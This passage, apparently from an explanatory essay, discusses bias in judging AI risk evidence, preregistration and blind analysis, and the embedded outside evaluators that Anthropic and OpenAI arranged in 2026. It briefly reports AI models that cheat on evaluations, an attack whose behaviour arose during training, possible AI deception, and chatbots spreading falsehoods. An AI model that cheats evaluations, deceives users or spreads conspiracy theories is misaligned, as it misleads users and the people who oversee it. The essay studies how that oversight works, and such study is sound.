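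DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning explains the loss. People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more, whereas people who had decided to ignore an unreliable source would be expected to write less. But someone who learns that a source is slanted has good reason to question it closely, which also takes more words. If people were defending their group, one would also expect the message to work better on strong partisans and on people who especially distrusted the other party. It didn't work noticeably better on either, though the comparisons may have been too weak to show a difference. An AI model rated how argumentative the transcripts were, which adds some uncertainty.

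Using a chatbot to reduce bias is harder when the subject is AI. A user can at least suppose that the chatbot's maker has no stake in a question like rent control, but the maker always has a stake in questions about the dangers of AI. Regardless of political party, a worried user will suspect that a reassuring chatbot is meant to protect its maker's sales, and a doubter will suspect that an alarming one is meant to advertise its maker's power.

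Even a neutral AI system can't help settle whether AI systems deceive people by saying that it is honest. A deceptive system would say the same, so the assurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Users can still check any facts the system cites. Chatbots' skill at persuasion can also mislead people. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite other experiments in which chatbots spread falsehoods and promoted conspiracy theories.

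### Deciding how to judge before seeing the result

One safeguard against bias is for researchers to publish their hypothesis and method before collecting data. Some psychology journals go further and accept a paper on its plan, whatever the result. Anne Scheel and her colleagues found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of papers accepted this way. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas, but it is still large enough to be worrying.

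Blind analysis protects the later stages. Physicists often hide the real answer from themselves, for instance by adding a secret number to the data, until they have made every decision about the analysis. Medicine has good evidence on a closely related method. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. On average, the assessors who knew this exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 per cent, measured in odds ratios.

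AI research has many uses for both fixing rules in advance and hiding irrelevant details from the people judging the evidence. METR already had a rule, fixed in advance, for scoring models that cheat. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration took a step toward this when they named their cruxes in advance. People who classify robotaxi crashes could work from descriptions that omit the company's name, one of the irrelevant details that sometimes changed the verdict of Jang's AI model.

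AI companies have also set thresholds for themselves in advance, with mixed results. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If informed people can't agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, setting it in advance has only partly reduced the room for wishful interpretation.

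### What confidentiality achieved in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, ran the program itself in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year because it expected people to be more open with a third party. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify.

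The scheme has received more than two million reports, many about errors that harmed nobody and that no crash investigator would have seen. How many lives this saved is harder to estimate, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. The reports also don't show how often errors happen, because people choose whether to send them.

Confidentiality affects which reports get made, not how well people reason about them. AI companies that publish their incidents can look worse than those that don't, and an employee who finds a problem may suffer for reporting it. A neutral body that collected reports under something like NASA's protections would weaken both incentives to stay silent. For AI this remains mostly a proposal, and some of the arrangements companies made in late 2026 conflict with it.

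### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any model was ready for release, so testing the finished product could not have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

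By the end of November the companies had announced the following.

| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access from October; METR will publish its results |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Work led by its AI business, Faculty, and paid for by Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December; results on released models only |
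| OpenAI | METR | A study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they examine nor depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

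OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, had already conceded the critics' main point in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. But Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and workspace. It will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

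The rules about talking to staff are the opposite of NASA's. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms, along with two that protect Apollo. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

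OpenAI had fired three safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI, thought people should welcome the programme and also say plainly that it broke the promise. Neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published any findings by the end of November.

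### Whether both camps believed what outsiders found

METR's earlier 11-week investigation of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. Anthropic says the agreement for that investigation is separate from its September pledge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also thought that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

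METR had already shown that it would contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

But readers can't check much of the November finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers can therefore pick a low or high figure according to which they prefer.

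Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details would help other companies go faster. That may be true. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it isn't obvious whether a report of runaway progress would raise or lower the share price.

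People who already expected rapid progress believed the report, and some of them became more worried. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his forecast only slightly because he had expected something similar. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their lower expectations are weak evidence against the suspicion that safety researchers find whatever they set out to find.

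How doubters would react is harder to judge, because none of these reactions comes from a prominent doubter. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* suggests why such a report might not move them. Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, says that people like him look at market indicators, while those who expect salvation or disaster listen to people in the industry. Someone who thinks this way could accept that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks and still see no reason to expect an economic upheaval. If doubters do think this way, embedded evaluators would mostly produce more of the kind of evidence that worried people already trust.

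Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the Hugging Face investigation incomplete, citing the short visit and the reliance on AI agents. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had already admitted both weaknesses. Better access would answer the complaint that OpenAI may still be hiding something. It would do less to persuade readers who think the whole field exaggerates the risk, since they may distrust METR as much as OpenAI.

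Apollo and Transluce have said what they will examine before anyone knows the results. Commentators could likewise write down now which results would make them more worried about OpenAI's models and which would make them less worried.
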